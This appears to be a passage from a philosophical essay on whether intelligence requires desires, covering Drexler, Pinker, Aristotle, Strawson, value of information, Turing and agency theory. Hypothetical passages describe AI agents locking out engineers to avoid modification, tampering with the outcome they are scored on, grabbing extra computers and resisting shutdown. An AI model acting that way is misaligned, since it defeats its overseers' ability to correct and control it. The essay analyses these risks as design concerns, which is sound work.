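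### No preference, preferring to do nothing and waiting for requests

An agent that prefers to do nothing has a goal, and a strong enough preference for inactivity can be a reason to act. Suppose an agent loses one point for every action it ever takes. It will normally keep still and ignore all requests. But if it learns that engineers are about to alter it so that it answers a hundred questions tomorrow, it will lock them out today, because it would lose only one point by doing so and a hundred by keeping still.

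A machine that acts only when asked may still have a reason to influence which requests it gets, depending on its design. A machine that gains a point for every request it fulfils has a reason to get people to send more, and one that loses a point for every request it fails to fulfil has a reason to stop people from sending difficult ones. A designer could avoid both problems by having the machine compare only the possible answers to the request it has just received and place no value on whether more requests arrive. A simpler machine might not rank outcomes at all and just run a program whenever a message came in.

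| | Nobody asks for anything | Someone asks for a proof | Engineers plan to alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no preferences | Could do anything, depending on how it breaks ties | Could do anything | Could do anything |
| Prefers never to act | Keeps still | Ignores the request | May act to stop them |
| Acts only when asked, and doesn't care whether anyone asks | Keeps still | Looks for a proof | Keeps still |

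Kaplan's superintelligence belongs in the last row. It reliably answers questions and does nothing else, so it isn't indifferent between all its possible actions. Even if a mind could lack all preferences, that wouldn't show that it would wait for input. Its design has to make it wait, as Kaplan assumes.

### Why the two go together in animals

Many people find it hard to imagine a highly intelligent mind that wants nothing, perhaps because every intelligent creature they have met wanted something. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that people fear a machine only if it wants something, however much it knows. It quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who told the World Economic Forum that four billion years of evolution had shown that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate". He added that AI agents had already shown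 they could acquire the will to survive.

Several scientists use evolution to argue that intelligence needs no motivation. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Human intelligence came from natural selection, a competitive process, so in our species reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and gathering resources. Pinker thinks people who fear that machines will seek power have mistaken a feature of the human brain for a feature of intelligence.

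Pinker also gives a reason unrelated to evolution. He explains reasoning as computation and, like Wiener, explains purpose as feedback control. A pocket calculator computes without controlling anything, and a thermostat controls a room's temperature with hardly any computation. This is a better argument for separability than the evolutionary one because it concerns how reasoning and purpose work. But what holds for a calculator may not hold for a superintelligence, and Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal. He calls goals "extraneous" to intelligence, which could mean that they come from somewhere else rather than that intelligence can do without them.

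The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar case in their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. They argue that AI systems didn't need to develop a survival instinct because they didn't evolve by natural selection, and that their intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it".

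Zador and LeCun also compare intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance. Female orangutans are mostly solitary and don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. This is useful evidence about dominance, but all these animals still want food and try to avoid injury. The comparison therefore supports Bostrom's claim that intelligent beings can have different goals, but not the claim that they can have none.

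### Drexler's responsive agency

Drexler's *The Resource Frame* (2026) goes further than Pinker, Zador and LeCun. He revised the essay in January 2026 to contrast two ways of thinking about AI. In the "creature frame", people expect an intelligent system to pursue its own goals, protect itself and resist control, as animals do. In the "resource frame", they think of intelligence as a pool of abilities that developers can combine and direct.

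Drexler's argument depends on what evolution and AI development each select. Evolution selects whole organisms, and one that doesn't survive long enough to reproduce leaves no descendants. AI developers select internal settings, designs and training methods according to how well the system performs tasks, and the system's own survival isn't one of their aims. An animal that never acted would starve, but a program can sit on a disk for years and still work when someone runs it. Drexler lists reproduction, self-modification, continuous existence and acting on the world as things that organisms need and AI systems can do without.

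He says that current AI systems show *responsive agency*, meaning they apply their intelligence to a task when someone prompts them or gives them a role. They can represent goals, reason about them and act on them. But he thinks these are patterns the systems have learned, whereas survival and reproduction have shaped everything about an animal.

Drexler, citing Bostrom, calls intelligence and goals orthogonal, then says that a system can be highly intelligent without autonomous goals. Bostrom's thesis doesn't show this, for the same reason that it doesn't support Boudry's "or none at all", so Drexler's claim has to rest on his own account of selection. The claim also covers only autonomous goals. A system with responsive agency still pursues goals while it carries out a task, so Drexler has at most described a mind with no goals of its own.

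He accepts that AI systems could acquire persistent goals from training with rewards, from imitating the goal-directed people whose writing they learn from, or from deliberate design. He considers these goals avoidable because they depend on particular choices.

Drexler compares AI development to breeding domestic animals, since people select AI systems for being useful and pleasing. The comparison only partly supports his case, because breeding made dogs friendlier and easier to train but didn't stop them from wanting things. A hungry dog will beg without being asked. Drexler could reply that breeders started with wolves, which already had drives, while AI developers start with random numbers. Whether training then adds drives is a separate question.

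### Boudry's two senses of "goal"

Boudry uses Drexler's account of selection to argue that much of the fear of AI comes from confusing the two senses of "goal" in Section 1: the drives of evolved creatures, which come with a self and an urge to survive, and the narrow targets of digital systems. He applies the same distinction to deception. A moth whose wings imitate something else doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but its genes have a stake in the deception because it affects how many copies of them there will be. Boudry argues that a chatbot has no such stake when it says something false, since its future doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it. He concludes that the chatbot is only imitating deception, just as it is only imitating love when it professes love.

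The distinction helps us avoid assuming that a machine with a target must also want to live. But each of Boudry's two senses combines several features that can occur separately. A system could pursue one aim for months, in many different situations, without a sense of self or any impulse to survive. Its goal would be too broad and persistent for his second sense and too impersonal for his first. One of his readers made a similar objection, saying that AI agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time and that the length of the tasks they can handle doubles about every seven months.

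Boudry's distinction also doesn't give an example of intelligence without goals, because a narrow target that a programmer chose still counts as a goal under the working definition in Section 1. If Boudry is right, AI systems lack the kind of goals that animals have, which supports Kaplan's expectation but not the broader claim that intelligence needs no goals of any kind.

### Whether evolution shows that they can separate

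If natural selection explains why intelligent animals want things, then those animals are a poor guide to a machine that natural selection didn't produce. The evolutionary explanation therefore weakens the common argument that an intelligent machine will want things because every intelligent being so far has.

But weakening an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Evolution gave birds both feathers and a way to get energy from food. Aeroplanes need energy to fly but don't need feathers. Knowing that both features evolved wouldn't have told an engineer in 1900 which one a flying machine could do without. The engineer would have had to understand how flight works, or look at other things that fly, such as bats, which have no feathers.

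Bats show that flight doesn't require feathers, but nobody has found an intelligent animal without desires to show that intelligence doesn't require wanting. Drexler thinks this is to be expected, because every mental ability in animals exists to support behaviour that helped them survive and reproduce. That may be true, but natural selection may either have added desires to a kind of thinking that could work without them or have made thinking depend on them.

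Drexler argues that his opponents have the harder job because they must show that every sufficiently capable AI will become a dangerous autonomous agent, while he needs only one workable design that won't. That is fair if the dispute is about what is possible. But it doesn't support his claims about what AI systems will be like by default, because one workable design doesn't show that developers will usually choose it. Even the claim about possibility requires someone to produce the design. AI systems that answer difficult questions and then stop are better evidence for that claim than anything about how animals evolved.

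## Whether anything could think without wanting something

Even if beliefs never produce desires, a mind might need desires to think. Thinking takes time, and there is always something else to think about, so a mind that wanted nothing might have no reason to work anything out.

### Idle gods

In *De Motu Animalium*, Aristotle listed what sets an animal in motion: reasoning, imagination, choice, wish and appetite. He thought these all came down to thought and desire. He held in *De Anima* that the intellect never moves anyone without desire, and in Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that thought "moves nothing" unless it is aimed at an end. This view is close to what Hume argued two thousand years later, and it suggests that a pure thinker would never do anything.

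Aristotle nevertheless believed in a god who does nothing but think. In Book 10 of the *Ethics*, he rules out the other things gods might do. It would be absurd for them to make contracts or return deposits, they have nobody to give money to, and there is no point in praising their self-control because they have no bad desires. But everyone supposes that the gods are alive and therefore active, not asleep like Endymion, the young man in Greek myth who never wakes up. That leaves only contemplation, which means thinking about the truth for its own sake.

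Aristotle counts thinking as an activity even when it doesn't lead to action. He says that practical thinking goes well when it is true and agrees with right desire, whereas contemplation only has to be true. So a pure thinker has a standard to meet that doesn't involve desire. But Aristotle's god may still want to keep thinking, because the *Metaphysics* describes its activity as a pleasure, and anyone who enjoys an activity usually wants to continue it.

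Epicurus, a young man when Aristotle died, believed in gods even idler than Aristotle's. They are immortal and perfectly happy, and they never get angry with people or do them favours. In Cicero's dialogue *On the Nature of the Gods*, an Epicurean explains that such a god does no work and enjoys its own wisdom and virtue. A critic replies that even children on holiday play games, and asks whether this god would stop being happy if it stirred.

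Kaplan's superintelligence differs from both Aristotle's god, who never stops thinking, and the gods of Epicurus, who ignore every prayer. It answers whatever people ask it, and between questions it is more like Endymion, who sleeps forever. But if it really wants nothing, it is unclear how it could think even when someone asks it a question.

### The objection to a thinker without desires

The case against such a thinker can be set out like this:

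1. Reasoning involves choosing what to attend to, which question to pursue and when to stop.
2. Choosing needs a standard of better and worse.
3. Only a mind that wants something has such a standard.
4. So a mind that wanted nothing would not reason.

The first premise is plausible because there are far too many possible thoughts to try them all. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with ten possible moves at each step. That makes 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a computer checking a billion a second would take more than 3,000 years to check them all. Mathematicians find proofs like this by ignoring nearly all the possible moves. Even a simple belief has endless useless consequences. For example, "it is raining" implies "it is raining or Paris is in Peru", "it is raining or Paris is in Chile", and so on.

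The second premise is true of any choice that isn't random. A mind could pick its next thought at random, as the indifferent agent in Section 5 might pick its next action, but it would hardly ever finish a proof. The third premise is the most open to doubt, and it is easy to overlook because people's standards usually come from something they want.

### Whether people choose their thoughts

In *Mental ballistics* (2003), Galen Strawson, who invented the Weather Watchers, challenged the idea that people choose most of their thoughts. He compares much of thinking to a thrown ball, because it carries on without further help from the will. *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli, 2017) quotes several of his examples. Strawson wants coffee and wonders where the filter papers are. He knows he has to go to Charing Cross and finds himself thinking about the best way to get there. He thinks that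 when people work on a problem deliberately, their only actions are setting their minds to it and keeping them there. They then wait for the "natural causality of reason" to produce an answer.

Christopher Peacocke, by contrast, counts deciding, judging, calculating, reasoning and trying as actions. Strawson would accept only trying from this list.

The freedom of thought doesn't settle whether thinking requires wanting something. Chaining someone up doesn't limit what they can imagine, as a review of *Mental Actions*, a collection of essays edited by Lucy O'Brien and Matthew Soteriou, observes. But it doesn't limit their nightmares either, and nobody calls a nightmare a free act.

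Seli thinks that Strawson's beliefs may have influenced how thinking feels to him. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, pairs of people moved a shared cursor around a screen. One of each pair was secretly working for the experimenters and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular object. The other person rated these stops as more intentional if they had heard the object's name just before the stop rather than 30 seconds earlier. In a later experiment, Lynn and colleagues had people read essays arguing against free will. People normally perceive the delay between a deliberate action and its result as shorter than it is, but they did so less after reading the essays. Both experiments involved physical actions, so they are only indirect evidence about thinking.

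Seli also argues that Strawson's test for an action is too strict. Strawson says reaching a conclusion is not an action, because people can do it only by doing something else, such as concentrating. But people turn on a light by pressing a switch, and turning on a light is still an action. Seli adds that even the mental efforts Strawson accepts as actions would fail this test.

Strawson's view weakens the objection less than it might seem to. Much of what reasoners choose, according to the first premise, is to set their minds to a problem and keep them there. His examples of thoughts that simply arrive also seem to depend on wanting something. He wondered about the filter papers because he wanted coffee. A desire can apparently guide what someone thinks even when they aren't directing their own thoughts.

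In *Mental agency and rational subjectivity*, Campbell and Greenberg (2023) look for a position between these extremes. They argue that philosophers who use agency to explain why people are responsible for their beliefs, and how people know what they believe, either credit people with an implausible kind of agency or appeal to agency when it adds nothing to the explanation. But they also reject the idea that people are mere spectators of their own minds, and suggest that some rational states are neither active nor passive. An example might be the belief of someone who sees wet windows and concludes that it is raining. They didn't decide to believe it, but unlike a headache, the belief depends on reasons, and they would give it up on learning that a neighbour had been washing the windows. If much of reasoning works like this, a mind could respond to reasons without choosing to.

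### Bilgrami's Oblomov

The hero of Ivan Goncharov's 1859 novel *Oblomov* is a landowner who can hardly get out of bed. Bilgrami (2010), in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment* and his replies to critics, discusses an exaggerated Oblomov who is completely passive and thinks about everything as an outside observer would. He might predict that he will stay in bed, but he never intends to stay or to get up. Bar-On (2007), in *Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, a review of the book that introduced this character, explains that such a man would have no genuine beliefs or desires, only states resembling them that "assail" him.

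The argument depends on distinguishing beliefs that are dispositions to behave in a certain way from beliefs that are commitments. For example, someone who believes there is a table in front of them ought also to believe that running into it will hurt, whether or not they have thought of this. People often fail to live up to their commitments, but according to Bilgrami, they have a commitment only if they are prepared to accept criticism for failing and to try to do better. The exaggerated Oblomov never tries to do anything, so he has no commitments, and therefore no beliefs of this kind.

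If Bilgrami is right, being detached from the world is very different from being passive. He points out that a scientist who studies the world with detachment is still an agent. She may not care how an experiment turns out, but she still has to try to interpret it correctly. The philosopher Calvin Normore takes Bilgrami to hold that anyone who gave up agency thoroughly enough would give up "mentality itself".

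However, Bilgrami accepts that beliefs also exist as dispositions, and his Oblomov could have plenty of those. Bar-On notes that the argument doesn't cover the simpler beliefs and desires that people may share with animals and small children, such as wanting a piece of fruit. The working definition of intelligence doesn't require commitments either, since dispositions might be enough to solve problems.

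A reasoner needs some way of correcting its mistakes, but Bilgrami allows in a footnote that trying to do better may involve a tendency to improve one's other tendencies. An engineer could presumably build a machine that tended to check its conclusions and remove contradictions. Bilgrami would deny that a commitment is only a tendency of this kind, but the machine would still find its errors.

It is also unclear whether being committed to the truth of a belief involves a desire. Thomas Baldwin, another of Bilgrami's critics, points out that it makes no sense to think "I believe it's raining, but it isn't", whereas a smoker can sensibly think "I want another cigarette, but I'm not going to have one". Baldwin concludes that beliefs and intentions bring commitments with them, while desires do so only when people endorse them. This shows that a desire can exist without a commitment, but not that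 a mind could have commitments without any desires. A defender of the idle superintelligence would need to show the second if Bilgrami were right about belief.

### What information is worth

Decision theory offers a more precise reason to think that a mind without wants would not bother to learn. Suppose a fair coin has landed under a cup, and someone will pay you 10 if you guess which side is up and nothing if you guess wrong. If you guess without looking, your expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If you look first, you are certain to win 10, so you should be willing to pay up to 5 for a look. A blurry photograph that shows the correct side 80% of the time would raise your expected payoff to 8, so it would be worth 3.

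In general, the value of a piece of information is:

VOI = Σ P(x) × max EU(a | x) − max EU(a)

Here *x* is something the agent might learn, P(*x*) is the probability of learning it, and EU(*a* | *x*) is the expected utility of action *a* once the agent knows *x*. "Max" means the expected utility of the best available action. The formula compares the utility the agent can expect if it learns before choosing with the utility it can expect if it chooses now. Information is worth nothing if it couldn't improve the choice. For example, knowing the year on the coin wouldn't help anyone guess which side is up.

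Now suppose the agent, like the one in Section 5, gives every outcome a utility of 5. Its expected utility is 5 whether it looks or guesses without looking, so looking is worth 0. The same is true of any other information, including the date of an asteroid impact or the cure for a disease, so an agent that is indifferent to all outcomes has no reason to learn anything.

An agent that wants nothing has no reason to avoid learning either. If looking under a cup cost money, it wouldn't mind losing the money. Whether it looks depends on how it chooses between options when it has no preference, so it might learn a lot by accident.

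The formula also concerns reasons for getting information, not the ability to use it. If someone else lifted the cup, an indifferent agent could see the coin and form an accurate belief about it. The ideal predictor in Section 4 likewise updates its predictions without any reward, but it receives its data and never has to decide where to look. An indifferent agent in a library would have no reason to open one book rather than another, or to open any of them.

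A mind could still be broadly intelligent without broad wants, because the reason it acquires knowledge can be someone else's. An agent that cared only about winning bets on coins would rarely have a reason of its own to study chemistry. But Kaplan's machine could know chemistry because its makers expected people to ask about it.

### Standards that come from the person asking

The machine's users can supply reasons too. Suppose the person betting on the coin asks the machine to look under the cup. The information is worth 5 to that person and nothing to the machine. The request specifies what to look at and what counts as a correct answer, and the machine can stop once it has seen the coin.

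Most requests leave many more decisions to the machine. Someone who asks for a proof doesn't say which intermediate result to try first. But the request still lets the machine choose between steps by how likely each is to lead to the proof. The machine can estimate that using mathematical knowledge, without any preference about which theorems are true.

It is harder to explain why the machine would adopt the user's standard. An accountant looks for errors in a client's books because she wants her fee or takes pride in her work. Without a motive like these, she would treat the request as just another fact about what the client wants. An indifferent agent could understand that someone wanted a proof and still have no reason to look for one. A standard from outside seems to affect only a mind already inclined to follow it. The third premise is true only if that inclination has to be a desire.

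### Why no argument can start a rock thinking

Lewis Carroll's 1895 short story "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" is about someone who won't draw a conclusion. The Tortoise accepts (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He doesn't accept (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets him to accept (C) that if A and B are true, Z must be true, but the Tortoise still doesn't accept Z. Adding (D) that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true doesn't help either, and Achilles could go on adding such statements forever.

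Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the story in his 2008 essay "Created Already in Motion". He thought the Tortoise lacked a process, not another belief. A mind that reasons must add Z to its beliefs when it has A, B and C, and no further statement can do this for it. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Created Already In Motion*, summarises the moral by saying that a rock can't run a program, however persuasive the program is. An argument can affect only a mind that already has such a process running.

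Yudkowsky applied the same idea to action. A mind might believe that pulling a toddler off the railway tracks has some special property, for which he invented the word "fuzzle". It would still leave the toddler there unless it was already set up to do things it believed were fuzzle. Calling the property "right" or "good" would make no difference.

This does not support the objection that a mind with no motives might be as inert as the rock, because a desire would not help the Tortoise any more than another belief would. Suppose he badly wants to believe whatever follows from his other beliefs. He still has to get from that desire, together with A, B and C, to believing Z. If he has no process for doing so, the desire is as useless to him as C was. A mind needs some process already in place before its beliefs or desires can have any effect.

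The first premise faces a similar regress. If a mind had to choose every step in its reasoning, it would first have to think about which step to choose, then choose the steps in that thinking too, and it would never get started. So Strawson must be right that some thinking happens without anyone choosing it, but this doesn't show that all of a mind's thinking could happen that way. Someone adding a long column of figures doesn't choose for seven and eight to make fifteen, but they may need a reason to start the column and to keep going to the end.

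### Whether following a standard is wanting something

Engineers could build a machine that starts this process when it receives a request. One example would be a program that looks for proofs. It estimates how likely each possible step is to lead to a proof, perhaps 0.7 for one and 0.2 for another, and tries the most promising first. It stops when it finds a proof or has tried a million steps. The program uses a standard to select what to work on and when to stop, but its estimates are more like beliefs than desires because they can be accurate or inaccurate. It tries the step with the highest estimate because its programmers designed it to, just as a working mind adds Z to its beliefs.

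Someone could insist that the program wants a proof. Dennett would probably allow this, since treating it that way would help predict which steps it tries. It also has a goal while it runs, under the working definition in Section 1, because it changes what it does when a step fails. On Millikan's account, finding proofs could even be the program's function, if its programmers kept the versions that found more of them.

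But if this is all that wanting involves, the objection establishes very little, only that anything that reasons must follow some standard while it is reasoning. The program could do that without minding being switched off halfway through, and without wanting anything before the request arrived. If wanting involves more, such as feeling attracted to something or being disposed to pursue it in many different situations, then the program has a standard without wanting anything, and the third premise is false.

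The example is fairly simple, and a superintelligence would have to handle much less definite requests. A program can easily check whether it has found a proof, but someone who asks what causes a disease may not know what a complete answer would look like. The machine might have to invent questions, abandon some, and notice that an unexpected result matters more than the one it was looking for. Human researchers rely partly on curiosity and boredom to do this. A machine would need something that does the same job, which could be a measure of how quickly its predictions are improving. Whether using such a measure would make it curious depends again on how much wanting involves.

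### Wanting only to be right

Suppose the objection is correct and every reasoner must at least want to get its answers right. Then an idle superintelligence would have one desire, and intelligence couldn't exist without desires. But wanting to answer a question correctly is much more limited than wanting to fill the world with paperclips. A machine that wanted only to answer the present question correctly wouldn't care who won the bet on the coin, or whether anyone ever asked it another question.

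Even this desire can turn into a desire about the world if the machine's designers describe it carelessly. Suppose the machine gets 1 for a correct answer about the coin and 0 for a wrong one. If it says "heads" without looking, its expected score is 0.5. It can raise this to 1 by looking under the cup before it answers, or by saying "heads" and then turning the coin heads up. In the terms of Section 3, the second method fits the world to the machine's answer, when the machine is supposed to fit its answer to the world. Its designers could prevent this by scoring the answer against the position the coin was in when the person asked the question.

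Wanting to be right is also different from wanting to know as much as possible. An agent that gained a point for every truth it learned would not be idle, because it would have reason to build telescopes, run experiments on anything within reach and stop people from switching it off.

A machine that cares only about the present question can also have reason to interfere. Suppose it is 99% sure of its answer and could become 99.9% sure by taking over more computers. The gain is small, but if the machine wants nothing else, it has no reason to leave the computers alone. Limiting its desire to one question is therefore not enough. A safer machine would want only to give the best answer it can find with the computer and time its users have allowed. It could work hard on a question and still have no reason to do anything until someone asked the next one.

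## Self-initiated activity as a mark of intelligence

When an accountant uses a calculator, people credit the accountant with doing the accounts. Some philosophers and scientists take the same view of every machine that only answers questions. However good its answers are, somebody else noticed the problem, decided it was worth solving and judged whether the answer was good enough. On this view, the machine extends its user's intelligence, and the idle superintelligence would just be a very good instrument.

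Someone who makes this objection can accept that a machine might think without wanting anything. They can grant that it works through every step of a proof and still deny that the intelligence is the machine's own.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

Ada Lovelace made a similar point in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She still hoped it would tell people things they didn't know. For example, astronomers' published calculations agreed exactly on only 101 of about 295 numbers describing irregularities in the moon's motion, and she hoped the engine would settle such disagreements. But people would have to supply the method and start the engine.

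To originate something can mean producing a new result or starting an activity. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wrote more about new results. He suggested that a person's original work might grow from a seed planted by a teacher, in which case it isn't clear that people can originate things in a way machines can't. He also reported that machines often surprised him. He thought critics overlooked this because they assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences, which would mean that working them out never taught anyone anything new.

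Near the end of the paper, Turing allowed that an idea put into a machine might have a brief effect and then die away, like the sound of a struck piano string. He compared this to a nuclear pile below its critical size, where a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that fades. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows. He thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them leads on average to less than one further idea. A few were supercritical and might turn one idea into a whole theory.

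A little arithmetic helps here. Suppose each idea leads on average to *r* others. If *r* is less than 1, a single idea from outside leads to this many in total, counting itself:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

That comes to 2 ideas when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. A mind could therefore do a lot of work on one request and still stop. If most people are subcritical, as Turing believed, then ceasing to produce ideas doesn't show a lack of intelligence.

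In Turing's comparison with an atomic pile, the first neutron comes from outside even when the pile is supercritical. So when he asks whether a machine could be supercritical, he is asking how much activity an outside input can set off, not whether the machine can start by itself. He didn't claim the comparison proved anything, and called it one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

### James's frogs and filings

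William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), proposed a test for telling intelligent from mechanical behaviour. Iron filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but he climbs any wall in his way. A frog under an upturned jar of water swims up for air, hits the glass, and searches until it finds a way down and out under the rim. Romeo and the frog vary their path to reach a fixed end, while the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing blocks them. James called the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means, the "mark and criterion" of mentality.

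Critics of the idle superintelligence can find support in William James. He wrote that sticks and stones seem to move only when something pushes them, and a machine that waits for requests behaves in roughly the same way. *Introduction to William James* quotes his view that a knower is "an actor" rather than a mirror that passively reflects the world.

But James's test concerns how an activity proceeds, not how it starts. In another of his examples, an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, and the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter has amputated that foot, the frog often uses the left one. Some physiologists took this as evidence of purpose in the spinal cord, though James didn't commit himself. He said of a similar experiment that the irritant "is what makes the end desired". If a response to an irritant can pass the test, so can a response to a question.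 James also held that people never remember anything without a cue.

A machine that tries a second line of proof when the first fails keeps the end fixed and varies the means. It has at least as good a claim to pass James's test as the frog does. It would fail only if the end also had to come from the machine itself, which James didn't require.

### Jonas on why living things must act

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave a reason for thinking that the source of the end does matter. His 1966 book *The Phenomenon of Life* helped to inspire a school of thought that traces mind back to the way organisms keep themselves alive. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

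1. A living thing continually replaces its own material. A bronze statue can keep the same bronze for centuries, but an amoeba has to build new parts out of what it eats.
2. It exists only while it keeps doing this.
3. So there is always something it needs to do, and events can be good or bad for it whatever anyone else thinks of them.
4. The material comes from outside, so it has to deal with its surroundings to get what it needs.
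5. Its activity therefore serves a purpose of its own.

Jonas wrote that for an organism "it is a matter of to be or not to be" whether it does what it has to do. A clock, like other artefacts, continues to exist without doing anything. He also thought a clock counts as one thing only because people treat it as one, while an organism's identity belongs to the organism itself.

A candle flame is a problem for this argument. It too lasts only while it takes in new material, and its heat melts the wax it needs, but few people would say that it has purposes. The difference is probably that an amoeba changes its behavior when food runs short, while a flame goes out. Staying alive also doesn't require constant activity. Laboratories keep bacteria in freezers for years, with their chemistry almost at a standstill, and then revive them.

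Even if Jonas is right that only living things have purposes of their own, it doesn't follow that only they are intelligent. That conclusion requires the further premise that solving a problem takes intelligence only if the solver has a stake in it.

### Three conditions for being an agent

In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, developed Jonas's approach into a definition. They thought earlier definitions relied too much on words like "action" and "goal" without explaining them. They proposed that a system is an agent if it meets three conditions:

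- *Individuality:* it distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A cell does this by making its own membrane. Gas in a bottle doesn't, because only the bottle holds it together.
- *Interactional asymmetry:* it is the source of its activity. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother is the one acting.
- *Normativity:* its activity can succeed or fail by standards that come from the system. The tremors of Parkinson's disease start in the person's own body, but they aren't attempts to do anything.

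The condition about being the source is the most relevant to self-initiated activity and the hardest to make precise. It can't mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. It can't just mean having the greater influence on what happens either, since a diver who has jumped off a cliff falls in much the same way as someone who slipped. Barandiaran and colleagues instead describe an agent as something that changes the terms on which it and its environment affect each other:

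dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they interact. The equations for S and E are symmetrical, because each affects the other. The third equation breaks the symmetry, because during some period T the agent's own state changes some of those conditions, p. For the diver, Q includes standing on solid rock. Her leg muscles change that, and gravity then pulls her down. If the wind had blown her off the rock, the environment would have made the change.

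An agent needs to make such changes only at certain times, so Barandiaran and colleagues don't rule out a system just because it is often idle.

Their example of an agent is a bacterium swimming towards food, and a hunting amoeba qualifies for the same reasons. It makes its own membrane and other parts, it moves by pushing out pseudopodia, and it starves if it keeps failing to catch anything. But some of what an amoeba does may not count as action. When it crawls towards a negative electrode, it moves under its own power but gets no known benefit, so the crawl seems more like a tremor than an action.

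*Transforming Agency* (2024), which Barandiaran later wrote with the philosopher Lola Almendros, applies the conditions to language models. It concludes that a language model doesn't make or maintain itself, since people and machines outside it do that. It's also unclear whether the individual would be the text going in, the mathematical operations on it, or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever it is processing. The model's standards come from outside too, because its developers choose the measure of error that training reduces. Nor is the model the source of its activity, since a prompt starts it and it then runs until it produces an output.

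Barandiaran and Almendros think language models fail that last condition only partly, because each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. When developers add memory, planning and tools, a model can steer itself a good deal by writing its own instructions. They compare this to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and leaves himself notes about what he is trying to do.

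| | Distinguishes itself from its surroundings | Is the source of its activity | Has its own standards of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person with a tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amoeba hunting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model | No | Partly, more so with memory and tools | No |

Part of their evidence about standards is weak. They write that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, but they also describe models trained to check and correct their own reasoning. Their stronger point is that nothing happens to a model when it fails.

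The definition doesn't restrict agency to living things. Barandiaran and Almendros think people maintain a second kind of identity through their habits, so that a philosopher's goals come partly from keeping up the life of a philosopher. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. A machine that had to sustain a comparable pattern through its own activity could in principle qualify as an agent.

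However, Barandiaran and Almendros use these conditions to judge agency, not problem-solving, and they accept that language models produce results that would take a lot of intelligence in a person. They report that the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the same systems "agency without intelligence", almost the opposite of what Meadows calls them. Floridi counts a system as an agent if it can act without outside control, which is a much easier standard to meet than keeping itself in existence.

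### What Noë, Lee and Meadows conclude about AI

The philosopher Alva Noë wrote in NHPR's *Artificial Intelligence, Really, Is Pseudo-Intelligence* (2014) that an amoeba has an intelligence that "far outstrips even the most powerful computers". It seeks food and turns its surroundings into a place where some things matter to it. Watson, the IBM computer that had beaten human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, did neither. Noë said that Watson hadn't even answered any questions. People used it to play *Jeopardy!*, just as they use clocks to tell the time. He still rejected the idea of thinking machines in *Computers Can't Think* (2024).

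The comparison with clocks overlooks the fact that Watson had to find answers to clues its makers hadn't seen, whereas a clock does the same thing whatever anyone wants to know. If all the doing had been on the human side, as Noë put it, some human should have been able to explain how to get each answer. Watson's engineers couldn't have done that without looking at what the machine did.

Noë also concedes that single-celled organisms are "not very bright". He seems to mean that amoebae have the beginnings of a mind and computers don't. That could be true, but it isn't a claim about which can solve more problems. Watson's range was narrow, but a machine that answers hard questions in every field would be far more intelligent than an amoeba by the working definition.

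In his 2020 book *Birth of Intelligence*, the neuroscientist Daeyeol Lee defines intelligence as the ability of living things to solve complex problems in many environments in order to replicate themselves. The Next Web's *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent* (2021) quotes him as saying that current AI isn't truly intelligent because it solves "the problems chosen by humans". He calls such machines surrogates of human intelligence.

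In The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Defining intelligence a talk with Daeyeol Lee* (2023), Lee gives the example of a parasitic worm that gets into a snail and makes it more likely to sit in bright sunlight, where a bird will probably eat it. This helps the worm, which has to get into a bird to reproduce. Lee credits the snail's behaviour to the worm's intelligence, and he thinks an AI system's behaviour expresses its designer's intelligence in the same way.

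The example shows that a body can carry out behaviour that serves something else, but a system can serve someone's purposes without getting its ability from that person. Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and that its developers found it improved as they removed human input. The developers who chose the games couldn't have chosen its moves. Similarly, we credit a student's proof to the student, even if the student wrote it only because a teacher set the exercise.

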